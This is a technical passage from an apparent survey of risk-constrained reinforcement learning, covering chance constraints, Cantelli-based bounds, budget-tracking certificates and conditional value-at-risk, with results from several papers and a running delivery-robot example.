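Tech Briefs, a magazine that covered this work by Ono and a colleague, describes the underlying idea as risk allocation, which means splitting a joint constraint into individual ones and distributing the risk among them. The simplest split is equal, so a 5% tolerance over 50 steps would allow each step a risk of 0.1%. A robot could then never pass through a gap that carried a 2% risk, even if the rest of the journey were perfectly safe. Limiting only the sum lets the algorithm accept the 2% risk at the gap, as long as the total stays within 5%.

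*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes the sum slightly differently. With steps numbered from 0 to $T$, an unsafe step adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to the total, a safe one subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this is the same limit as before. With discounting, late violations count for too little, so the designer has to shrink the allowance of $\delta/(T+1)$ per step to compensate. For 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the paper's formula cuts it to about 58% of that value.

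Ono and colleagues solve the resulting problem with a multiplier, but they assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities:

1. Choose a multiplier λ and charge it for every unsafe step, on top of the mission's ordinary costs.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state.
3. Work backwards again to find the expected number of unsafe steps under that policy.
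4. Raise λ if this number is above the tolerance and lower it if it is below, using a root-finding method to close in on the right value.

This typically took 10 to 30 rounds in simulations. Ono and colleagues tested how much caution the method adds by planning paths around obstacles and simulating each policy 10,000 times.

| Tolerance | Simulated failure rate | Expected unsafe steps per episode |
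|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 0.087 |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.0095 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.0009 |

The last failure rate is based on about six failures, so it is only a rough estimate. Still, using Boole's inequality left little of the allowed probability of failure unused here.

Some of the risk tolerance can also go unused because a change in λ makes the planner jump from one policy to a very different one. In a simulated Mars landing on real terrain, with four million possible positions and a tolerance of 1%, the planner aimed near one scientific target, with an expected drive of 638 metres after landing. At 0.1% it switched to a safer area, with an expected drive of 645 metres, but the bound on the probability of failure fell to 0.016%, about a sixth of what the tolerance allowed. No value of λ produced a policy between these two.

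Boole's inequality is much looser when unsafe steps come in clusters. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck in a hazard for 20 steps and is otherwise safe. The inequality bounds the probability of any unsafe step by the expected number of unsafe steps, which is 0.2, or 20%. A designer who used this bound with a tolerance of 5% would reject the robot, even though its actual probability of 1% satisfies the joint constraint. This problem hardly affects a lander, because it touches down only once.

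### Bounding the tail with the mean and variance

For a limit on total cost, there is a different bound that uses only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, when $\mu$ is below $d$,

$$\Pr(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ gives the condition

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta} - 1} \;\le\; d.$$

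Under Cantelli's inequality, a tolerance of 2% means the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the ceiling. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The margin is larger because the inequality holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance, and no tighter bound based only on those two numbers does. Route R, whose cost has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, is a worst case when the ceiling is 10, because the bound is then exactly 1%, the true probability of harm. With a ceiling of 5, the bound is about 4%, although the true probability is still 1%.

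*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) turns this condition into a learning method called Canary, which extends CPO. The variance depends on the square of the total cost, which can be written as a sum over steps if the agent keeps a running total. When the cost so far is $y$, a further cost of $c$ raises the square by $c^2 + 2yc$. Twenty scratches costing 1 each therefore add 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39, which sum to 400, the square of 20.

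Canary's main advantage is that it learns from more episodes. A designer could instead give CPO a cost of 1 for each episode that goes over the ceiling and 0 for every other episode. But if 2% of episodes go over, the other 98% contribute nothing to the estimate of how to improve safety. With Canary, any episode with a non-zero cost contributes to the mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess showed that, under several assumptions, this keeps Canary's estimates stable as the tolerance shrinks, provided most episodes have some cost. The delivery robot wouldn't benefit, because 99% of trips on route R have zero cost.

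Canary was tested with a tolerance of 2% on three simulated tasks. One robot had to run on a limited battery, another had to reach targets among hazards, and a third agent had to cross an icy grid. The table compares Canary with PPO, which had no limit, and with CPO using the 0-or-1 cost. Each method was trained 30 times.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the ceiling | Runs within tolerance | Reward |
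|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Hazards | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Ice | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the safest method on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On the battery task, its risk was only a tenth of the permitted level, and its reward was less than half of CPO's.

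On the battery and hazard tasks, all 60 Canary runs settled on policies that broke the Cantelli condition. Most still met the 2% tolerance because the condition is much stricter than necessary. Tangri and Calliess found that assuming a normal distribution to recover some reward would badly underestimate violations. On the battery task, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance predicted about one violation in a billion episodes, roughly two million times too few.

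### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

The robot with two gardens could avoid trouble by remembering, at the second garden, whether it had crossed the first. Adding such memory to the state makes it possible to compute the violation probability exactly.

One bit of memory is enough to record whether an episode has entered an unsafe state. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), the bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first unsafe state, so the probability of a safe episode is the expected value of the bit at the end. This turns a joint chance constraint into a limit on an expectation, and a robot that spends 20 steps stuck in a hazard counts as one failure. Schmid and Fochesato proved that an optimal policy needs this bit and may also need to mix two non-random policies.

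For a limit on total cost, the agent has to track how much of the limit is left. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use this remaining budget to learn safe policies when the transition probabilities are unknown.

Let $q(s,b,h)$ be the probability that the budget runs out, given that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ with a budget of $b$ left. If the policy takes action $a$, which uses up $w$ of the budget, then

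$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q(s',\, b-w,\, h+1).$$

At the final step, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Recursions of this form are called Bellman equations, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses them to compute expected reward.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's episode is a day with two trips, both on route M, and the budget is 1. The first trip uses up the budget with probability 10%. If it does, the second trip exceeds the budget with probability 10%; otherwise, the second trip cannot exceed it. The violation probability for the day is therefore 10% × 10% = 1%. A policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can avoid violations entirely by switching to route S after a harmful first trip.

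Lu and Yi consider tasks that go on indefinitely with discounted costs, so they have to make the table of $q$ values finite. They ignore costs after a horizon $H$, by which time the discounted remainder is tiny, and set aside part of the budget to cover it. They also round the starting budget down and every charge up. These approximations are all cautious, so a policy that passes the rounded test also satisfies the original constraint. However, the test may reject an acceptable policy if its total cost often ends just below the ceiling.

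### The pessimistic certificate

The recursion requires the transition probabilities, which the learner has to estimate. Lu and Yi assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. The learner draws $n$ next states for each pair and records their frequencies $\hat P_{s,a}$. It then considers every distribution $p$ that is reasonably consistent with those frequencies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_{s,a} \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \frac{(k-1)\log(n+1) + \log(|S||A|/\zeta)}{n}.$$

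KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from the observed frequencies. There are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and $k$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the true distributions all fall within these sets.

At each step of the recursion, the learner uses the distribution in the set that makes a violation most likely. This produces a pessimistic certificate, a number at least as large as the true violation probability whenever the sets contain the true distributions. The sets include distributions that give some probability to outcomes absent from the sample. With the settings of Lu and Yi's main experiment, an outcome that never appeared in 1,000 draws could still have a probability of about 3%, and one that never appeared in 5,000 draws could have a probability of about 0.7%.

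If a learner estimates the risk of many policies from the same data and chooses the one that looks best, that policy's low estimated risk may be partly luck. Testing every policy on fresh data would avoid this common problem, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Lu and Yi's method needs only one set of distributions per state and action. If these sets contain the true distributions, the certificates are valid for every policy, including one chosen after looking at the data.

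The algorithm computes the certificates with a slightly reduced tolerance and returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. If none passes, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

### How much data the certificate needs

Lu and Yi proved that, up to constants and logarithms, a sufficient total number of samples is

$$k\,|S|\,|A| \left( \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3 g^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\, m^2} \right).$$

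With this many samples, the algorithm has a probability of at least $1-\zeta$ of returning a policy that satisfies the true chance constraint. The policy's reward is within $g$, plus any error from the planning step, of the best reward among policies that satisfy the rounded constraint by a margin $m$.

The factor $|S||A|$ appears because the learner must sample every action in every state. The term with $g$ reflects the data needed to estimate reward, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. The term with $m$ reflects the data needed to certify safety. If the best policies have violation probabilities very close to the tolerance, the learner needs a lot of data to show that they are within it.

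The reward term has two more powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ only because reward is on a different scale. Lu and Yi let each step's reward be as large as 1, so the discounted total can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, while a probability never exceeds 1. If $g$ is a fraction $f$ of the largest possible total, the reward term becomes $1/((1-\gamma)f^2)$, which has the same form as the safety term. Estimating the violation probability to within 1% therefore takes about as much data as estimating the reward to within 1% of its range.

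An earlier bound by Yi, Lu and Chenye Wu grew with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The new bound cannot be improved much, because Lu and Yi proved that any method of learning non-random policies needs about that many samples in the worst case. Their proof uses problems in which each state has one action that is slightly safer than the others. A policy can be safe overall only if it chooses the safer action in almost every state, and each sample gives very little information about which action that is.

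They conclude that chance constraints are hard to compute with but don't necessarily require more data. This conclusion depends on two assumptions, one of which is that $k$ is fixed and known, so each action can lead to only a few different states. That assumption is more realistic for a board game than for a street full of pedestrians.

The other assumption is that the learner has a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best certified policy in a given class. Lu and Yi show that this is a strong assumption. If a robot passes a series of items and can take or leave each one, with the item's value as its reward and its weight as its cost, then finding the best policy within the budget is the knapsack problem. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. Chance-constrained planning is therefore NP-hard for policies that don't randomise, even when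 nothing about the world is uncertain.

### The battery and the chain

Lu and Yi's main experiment used a simulated electricity network with 14 connection points and a battery at one of them. The battery could charge, discharge or idle, and the cost measured how badly the transmission lines were overloaded. The limit allowed at most a 15% probability that the total discounted overload would exceed 0.30. There were 176 states and five actions, and the learner chose from 145 ready-made policies, which was few enough to check every one.

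For comparison, Lu and Yi used a limit on average cost. When costs can't be negative, the probability that the cost exceeds $d$ is at most the average cost divided by $d$ (Markov's inequality), so an average of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 satisfies the chance constraint. The comparison method could also choose randomly between policies at the start of an episode.

The experiment included 60 trials at each sample size. With up to 1,000 samples per state and action, no policy satisfied the certificate. At 1,500, a policy satisfied it in 59 trials, though not the best one. The certificate method found the best policy in 52 trials at 4,000 samples and in all 60 at 5,000. The average-cost method returned no policy until it had 20,000 samples. All 599 policies that satisfied the certificate were safe under the true probabilities.

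The best policy earned a reward of 4.464, only very slightly more than the 4.455 earned by the best policy that the average-cost limit allowed, even with perfect knowledge. Choosing from a list of 145 took 5,000 samples per pair, or 4.4 million in total.

The difference was larger in an artificial test, a chain of eight decisions between a safe action and a riskier one with a higher reward. The tolerance was 13%. With eight million samples per pair, the certified policies averaged a reward of 4.400, close to the best possible 4.404, while the average-cost method averaged 3.908. The advantage over an average limit ranged from almost nothing to about 13% in these two tests. Both tests are much smaller than the problems people usually solve with neural networks.

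### Following the gradient

For larger problems, a learner can adjust the policy directly in the direction that lowers the violation probability. This direction, given by the gradient, is hard to estimate because each episode either breaks the limit or doesn't, so a tiny change in one action usually makes no difference to the outcome.

Lu and Yi's second algorithm gets round this by making the actions in violating episodes less likely, without needing to estimate the transition probabilities. After training, it tests one policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if an upper bound on its violation probability is within the tolerance. On the chain of eight decisions, the algorithm trained on 168 million simulated episodes. The accepted policy had a true violation probability of 12.6% and earned 4.295, while the best randomised policy they could find earned 4.510. The safety test comes with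 a guarantee, but the search for reward can stop at a policy that is hard to improve by small changes, even if a better one exists.

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a smooth function that is close to 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. The product of these values over the episode approximates the joint safety probability, and it is differentiable given a differentiable model of the world. Earlier methods had usually followed the gradient of a bound on that probability instead, including, according to Peng and colleagues, the method in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020).

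Their other contribution concerns the multiplier. Let $\Delta$ be the required safety probability minus the current one. A fixed penalty weight responds only to the present value of $\Delta$, while the standard Lagrangian method responds to its accumulated total $I$. Peng and colleagues use both:

$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + K_S\,\Delta), \qquad \lambda = \max(0,\, K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I).$$

Engineers call this proportional-integral control. $K_P$ and $K_I$ are fixed weights, and $K_S$ deals with a problem that gets worse as the tolerance gets smaller. Suppose the required probability is 99.9% and an untrained policy is safe half the time. With no correction, $I$ grows by about 0.5 per round, so ten such rounds add 5. But once the policy is perfectly safe, $\Delta$ is only −0.001, and $I$ needs about 5,000 rounds to come back down. Until then, the multiplier is far too high and the policy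 is more conservative than necessary. Peng and colleagues therefore set $K_S$ to 0 when the shortfall is above 0.2, to 0.3 when it is between 0.05 and 0.2, and to 1 when it is below 0.05.

The method was tested on a simulated car that earned more reward for driving fast and close behind another car, but had to keep a minimum gap for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The required probability of keeping that gap was 90% in one test and 99.9% in the other. The method met both requirements and earned the most reward among the methods that did. A small fixed penalty fell short of the required safety, while a large one oscillated, as did the ordinary Lagrangian method at 90%. Each round used 4,096 simulated episodes, so a policy at exactly 99.9% would have produced only about four violations. For a tolerance of one in a million, the same approach would need an enormous number of simulations.

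None of this keeps the agent safe during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses that separate problem by correcting individual actions.

### After the limit is broken

Once an episode has violated a joint chance constraint, further harm doesn't increase the violation probability. A policy whose state tracks whether a violation has occurred, or how much budget remains, can therefore act carefully until the first violation and then pursue reward without restraint. In the delivery robot's two-trip day, a robot that had exceeded its budget on the first trip would have no reason to avoid route R on the second.

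A policy may reduce its operating costs by deliberately choosing unsafe actions, because the constraint tolerates failure in a share of episodes. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example in which one action has no operating cost but is certain to be unsafe, while the other has an operating cost of 1 and leads to a safe episode half the time. Minimising operating cost therefore favours giving up on safety wherever safe actions have a high operating cost. The paper proposes optimising over safe episodes only, but this makes the problem harder to solve because the present state no longer contains all the relevant information. Schmid and Fochesato concluded that jointly constrained policies can be "controversial" for many applications.

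A designer can avoid part of this problem by ending the episode at the first violation. That works for a lander that has crashed, but a delivery van still has to drive back after hitting a parked car.

### A rare grave harm passes the test

With a tolerance of 5% for any harm, the delivery robot can't use route M, which causes harm on 10% of trips, but it can use route R, which causes harm on 1%. The designer's limit therefore leads the robot to take R every time and earn 10, although the harm on R is ten times as large (in the earlier illustration, a broken leg rather than a scratched car door).

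The robot would still take R on every trip however large the harm there, even if it were 1,000 instead of 10. With a limit of 0.1 on average harm, that increase would raise R's expected harm from 0.1 to 10, and the robot could take R on no more than one trip in a hundred. Ashton's objection that a single permitted level of risk ignores severity therefore applies fully to the chance constraint.

The designer can do better by raising the harm threshold. Suppose the probability of harm greater than 5 must not exceed 0.5%. Route M now passes, because its harm is only 1, and route R fails. A robot that must commit to one route takes M, but a robot that chooses between routes at random could still take R on up to half of its trips.

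Lu and Yi's formulation also allows several constraints at once, each with its own ceiling and tolerance. A designer could permit a 10% probability of any harm, 0.5% of harm above 5 and 0.01% of harm above 50. This is a sensible improvement, but somebody has to choose all six numbers, and severity still matters only when it crosses a ceiling, so a harm of 6 counts the same as a harm of 49.

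## Limits on the worst outcomes: conditional value-at-risk

A designer who cares how far harms exceed the ceiling can average the worst harms instead of counting how many exceed it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst share α of outcomes. If α is 5% and a policy runs for 1,000 episodes, CVaR is roughly the average harm in the worst 50.

### The worst 5% of deliveries

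Value-at-risk (VaR) marks the edge of the tail. It is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : \Pr(C > z) \le \alpha\}$$

CVaR averages the values-at-risk from the very worst outcome up to that edge:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du$$

Many authors instead use α for the confidence level, so their "CVaR at 95%" is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Below, α always means the share of worst outcomes being averaged.

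With α at 5%, the delivery robot's routes are easy to work out. Route M causes a harm of 1 on 10% of trips, so every trip in its worst 5% has a cost of 1, and its CVaR is 1. The worst 5% of trips on route R consist of the 1% with a harm of 10 and another 4% with no harm at all, which gives

$$\frac{1\% \times 10 + 4\% \times 0}{5\%} = 2.$$

A limit of 1 therefore allows M and forbids R. The 5% chance constraint on any harm had the opposite result. The robot now takes M on every trip and earns 8. If the harm on R were 1,000 instead of 10, R's CVaR would rise to 200.

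### The Rockafellar and Uryasev formula

To compute CVaR from the definition, an algorithm has to find the edge of the tail first, and the edge moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]}{\alpha} \right\}$$

Here $(C-z)^+$ is the excess of the cost over $z$, or zero if the cost is below $z$. Raising $z$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by $\Pr(C>z)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two changes cancel when the probability of exceeding $z$ equals $\alpha$, which makes $z$ the value-at-risk. The formula then adds the average excess within the tail to the value-at-risk, which gives the average cost in the tail.

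For route M, $z = 0$ gives 0 + 0.1/0.05 = 2 and $z = 1$ gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the minimum is 1. For route R, $z = 0$ gives 2 and $z = 1$ gives 1 + 0.09/0.05 = 2.8, so the minimum is 2.

The formula turns a limit on the tail into a limit on an expectation with one extra unknown, $z$, which an algorithm can adjust together with the policy. Because CVaR is the minimum of the expression over all $z$, a poor choice of $z$ can only overestimate it, which makes the algorithm too cautious. For a fixed policy, the expression is convex in $z$, so the best $z$ is easy to find. The excess also changes gradually with cost, whereas the yes-or-no outcome in a chance constraint jumps.

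A further benefit in finance is that the whole expression is jointly convex in $z$ and the amounts an investor puts into each asset, provided the loss is a convex function of those amounts. This doesn't carry over to lotteries over policies, where, as with chance constraints, an equal mix of two feasible policies may be infeasible. The delivery robot meets the limit of 1 if it always takes M, and also if it tosses a coin between R and S. But if it tosses a coin to choose between those two policies, its CVaR is 1.45, because the worst 5% of trips then consist of 0.25% with a harm of 10 and 4.75% with a harm of 1.

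### Coherence

In finance, a measure of risk is coherent if it has four properties:

- If one activity costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by the same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two activities together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

CVaR has all four properties, while VaR can fail the last one. Suppose a factory has two independent machines, and each has a 4% chance of causing a harm of 10 in a given year. With α at 5%, each machine has a VaR of 0, because its chance of causing harm is below 5%. But the chance that at least one machine causes harm is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the VaR of the whole factory is 10. A manager who checked each machine separately and required a VaR of 0 would approve both, even though the factory as a whole fails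 that test.

Each machine has a CVaR of 0.04 × 10 / 0.05 = 8. The factory's worst 5% of years consist of the 0.16% of all years in which both machines cause harm, for a total of 20, and another 4.84% with a harm of 10. The factory's CVaR is 10.3, well below the sum of the two machines' CVaRs, 16.

CVaR can also be read as a worst-case average. An imaginary opponent changes the probabilities of outcomes to make the average cost as high as possible, but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α. When α is 5%, that limit is 20. The opponent can raise the 1% chance of harm on route R to 20%, which gives an average cost of 2, and the 10% chance on M to the maximum of 100%, which gives an average cost of 1.

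*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this reading to decisions over time. An opponent multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, and the product of the multipliers along any episode can be at most 1/α. If that limit is 20, the opponent could make one bad transition 20 times as likely, or one 4 times and the next 5 times as likely, but couldn't make the worst possible change at every step. A policy with a low CVaR is therefore protected against errors in the model of the world, within the same limit. This helps if nobody is sure that the chance of harm on R is 1% rather than 3%.

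### A CVaR limit implies a chance constraint

If the CVaR is at most $d$, the cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most α. If that probability were greater than α, every outcome in the worst share α would be above $d$, and so would their average, which is the CVaR.

The converse fails, because a policy can satisfy a chance constraint and still violate the CVaR limit. On route R the harm exceeds 1 on only 1% of trips, so R satisfies a chance constraint with a ceiling of 1 and a tolerance of 5%, but its CVaR is 2. Meeting the CVaR limit also guarantees the chance constraint only for costs strictly above the limit. Route M has a CVaR of exactly 1 and its harm never exceeds 1, but the harm equals 1 on 10% of trips.

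The Canary method uses a test based on Cantelli's inequality, which is even stricter than the CVaR test. Tangri and Calliess note that it amounts to limiting the highest CVaR among all distributions with the same mean and variance. Every policy that passes the Cantelli test therefore passes the CVaR test, and every policy that passes the CVaR test satisfies the chance constraint.

### Learning under a CVaR limit

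Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, built the formula into one of the first learning algorithms for CVaR limits. Written in terms of reward, their Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, z, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(z + \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-z)^+\big]}{\alpha} - d\right).$$

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

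1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Raise $z$ if more than a share α of the episodes have a cost of at least $z$, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Make the actions in high-reward episodes more likely, and those in episodes above $z$ less likely. The push against a costly episode is proportional to its excess over $z$, multiplied by λ/α.
4. Update λ as in the basic Lagrangian method, with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

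The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that $z$ moves fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. By the time the policy has changed noticeably, $z$ has settled at the edge of the new tail. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues used this difference in speed to prove that, under some technical conditions, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes can't improve.

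Learning from whole episodes is noisy when episodes are long, so a second group of algorithms in the same paper updates the policy after every step. The agent's state includes an allowance that starts at $z$ and falls with each cost (with an adjustment for discounting). If the allowance is negative at the end of the episode, the agent incurs an extra cost of λ/α times the shortfall. Standard methods can handle this because the excess over $z$ is now an ordinary cost at the last step.

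They tested the algorithms on a simulated buyer who has 20 steps to buy some goods. At each step the price doubles with probability 65% or halves with probability 35%, and waiting costs 0.1. The CVaR constraint limited the average cost of the worst 5% of purchases to 3. The alternative, a chance constraint, allowed the total cost to reach 3 at most 5% of the time. They evaluated each trained policy on 10,000 simulated purchases.

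| Updates | Limit | Average cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After whole episodes | None | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| | Chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| After each step | None | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| | Chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

The last row shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. The chance constraint lowered the VaR from 3.220 to 2.300, as intended, but the average over the worst 5% rose from 3.331 to 4.006, so the worst purchases were worse on average than with no limit. The CVaR limit lowered both numbers and raised the average cost by about a fifth.

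The whole-episode version was more cautious than the limit required. Its CVaR was 2 when the limit allowed 3, and its average cost was 70% higher than with no limit. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to local optima. They add that a suitable mixture of the cautious policy and the unconstrained one would raise the CVaR to the limit and reduce the average cost.

### Few episodes fall in the tail

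With α at 2%, a batch of 1,000 episodes has only 20 in the tail, and the algorithm learns about the worst outcomes from those 20. Tangri and Calliess showed that, under several assumptions, the variance of a simple CVaR estimate divided by its square is proportional to 1/(αN), where N is the number of episodes. An estimate for the worst 1% therefore needs about five times as many episodes as one for the worst 5% to reach the same relative variance.

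They also compared Canary with two methods that limit CVaR, on the same three tasks and with the same 2% tolerance. CPPO adds a multiplier to PPO. CVaR-CPO extends CPO and uses a network that predicts the distribution of costs. The table gives averages over 30 training runs.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the ceiling | Runs within tolerance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
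| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Hazards | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Ice | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

A policy that met the CVaR limit would also have met the chance constraint, so the runs that ended up above 2% must have violated their CVaR limit too. The CVaR limit is stronger in theory, but in practice it is only as reliable as the estimate of the tail. CVaR-CPO still looks respectable on the hazards task, where it was within tolerance as often as Canary and earned more reward (6.4 against 4.0).

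CVaR-CPO's predictive network is a distributional critic, the usual remedy. Such a critic predicts the distribution of the remaining cost for each state and action, often as a set of quantiles, and the average of the highest quantiles is the CVaR estimate. Every episode, including the harmless ones, helps train the network. However, Tetteh and Fleming point out that the critic usually predicts the discounted cost from one state and action onwards, rather than the undiscounted cost of a complete episode.

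A method can therefore train against CVaR without anyone knowing whether its worst episodes are safe. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) combines a quantile critic with a multiplier that follows the CVaR of actual episodes, but according to Tetteh and Fleming, its benchmark tables report only mean cost. *BCPPO* (2026), another tail-aware method, uses a disagreement signal during training and states that the signal's value is not a strict guarantee about the tail.

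### Too cautious to find the safe route

An agent that avoids rare disasters may also avoid the experience it needs for learning. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this in a small maze with two paths to the goal. The short path has a higher reward and a lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost extremely high. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit.

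An agent that limited only its average cost took the short path. The long path is the right choice under a CVaR limit, but an agent trained with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an established risk-averse method, took neither path when the guard was rare enough. McCarthy and colleagues think this agent explored too little and overestimated the cost of the long path, so it never learned that the path was acceptable.

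Their own method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), uses a separate policy for gathering experience:

1. Train several critics on the same experience, each from a different random start. They tend to disagree about actions that the agent has rarely tried.
2. For each action, add a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward and subtract a multiple from the predicted worst-case cost.
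3. Shift the agent's next action towards those that look best on these optimistic figures, with a weight on cost that rises when even the optimistic cost is above the limit.

The policy the agent is learning doesn't use the optimistic figures. ORAC found the long path in the maze. McCarthy and colleagues also report better combinations of reward and cost than existing risk-averse methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks and in a simulator of energy use in buildings. The drawback outside a simulator is that the agent is designed to try actions whose danger is still unknown.

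Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms, all of which limit average cost, on three tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. They then tried four families of stronger limits on the hazard tasks, in 38 training runs. These included keeping the remaining budget in the state, adjusting the penalty multiplier based on the worst recent episodes, and using a quantile critic. As the penalties grew, reward fell to almost nothing, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25.

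They had much more success with robots that had to run without breaking a speed limit. A modified version of ORAC kept the worst-tenth average within budget in every run on three of four such tasks. On one of them, a simulated cheetah, the average was 0, compared with 597 for a standard method with a multiplier, which earned only slightly more reward. On four hazard tasks, neither the modified ORAC nor the two standard methods they compared it with ever met the limit.

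Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A policy for a running robot usually can. In one of the hazard tasks, only 7% of episodes were both safe and highly rewarded. The explanation is plausible, but all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures in hazard tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

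Two details weaken the case for CVaR in particular. On two of the running tasks, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with one on average cost and kept the optimistic exploration, and the worst outcomes stayed safe in every run. They also set the multiplier by hand, at 20 to 30 for running and 0.06 to 0.15 for hazards, which brings back the guesswork about weights that a constraint was supposed to remove.

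### Why planning needs a larger state

Unlike expected reward, CVaR has no Bellman equation in the original states. The worst 5% of all episodes might include half of the episodes that pass through one state and none of those that pass through another, so an agent can't tell from its current state alone which of its possible futures fall in that 5%.

Tracking the running total of cost fixes this. For any fixed $z$, the agent faces an ordinary problem with a final penalty on any total cost above $z$, and its best action depends only on the time, the state and the total so far. The designer then searches over $z$. Once the total exceeds $z$, each further unit of cost adds λ/α to the penalty, so the agent still has a reason to be careful after an accident, which a chance constraint doesn't provide.

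The running total can take many values, which slows the calculation. The penalty also arrives only at the end, so the agent gets little guidance along the way. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) reformulate the problem so that the agent receives a signal at every step. They prove that the resulting algorithms converge, and they bound the error from rounding the extra variable.

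### The decomposition that failed

For several years, many researchers preferred a different extra variable, the current risk level. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it seemed to offer the best policies for every α in a single calculation. The idea starts from a correct identity for a fixed policy. If $p_s$ is the probability of reaching state $s$ next,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_w \sum_s w_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha w_s/p_s}(C \mid s), \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1, \quad 0 \le w_s \le \frac{p_s}{\alpha}.$$

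The weight $w_s$ is the share of the tail that comes from state $s$. If half of all episodes pass through $s$, and these include all of the worst 5%, the tail is the worst 10% of the episodes through $s$.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues turned this identity into a method for finding policies. Their algorithm works backwards, choosing the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They stated a theorem that the result was optimal, and a series of later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles relied on that theorem.

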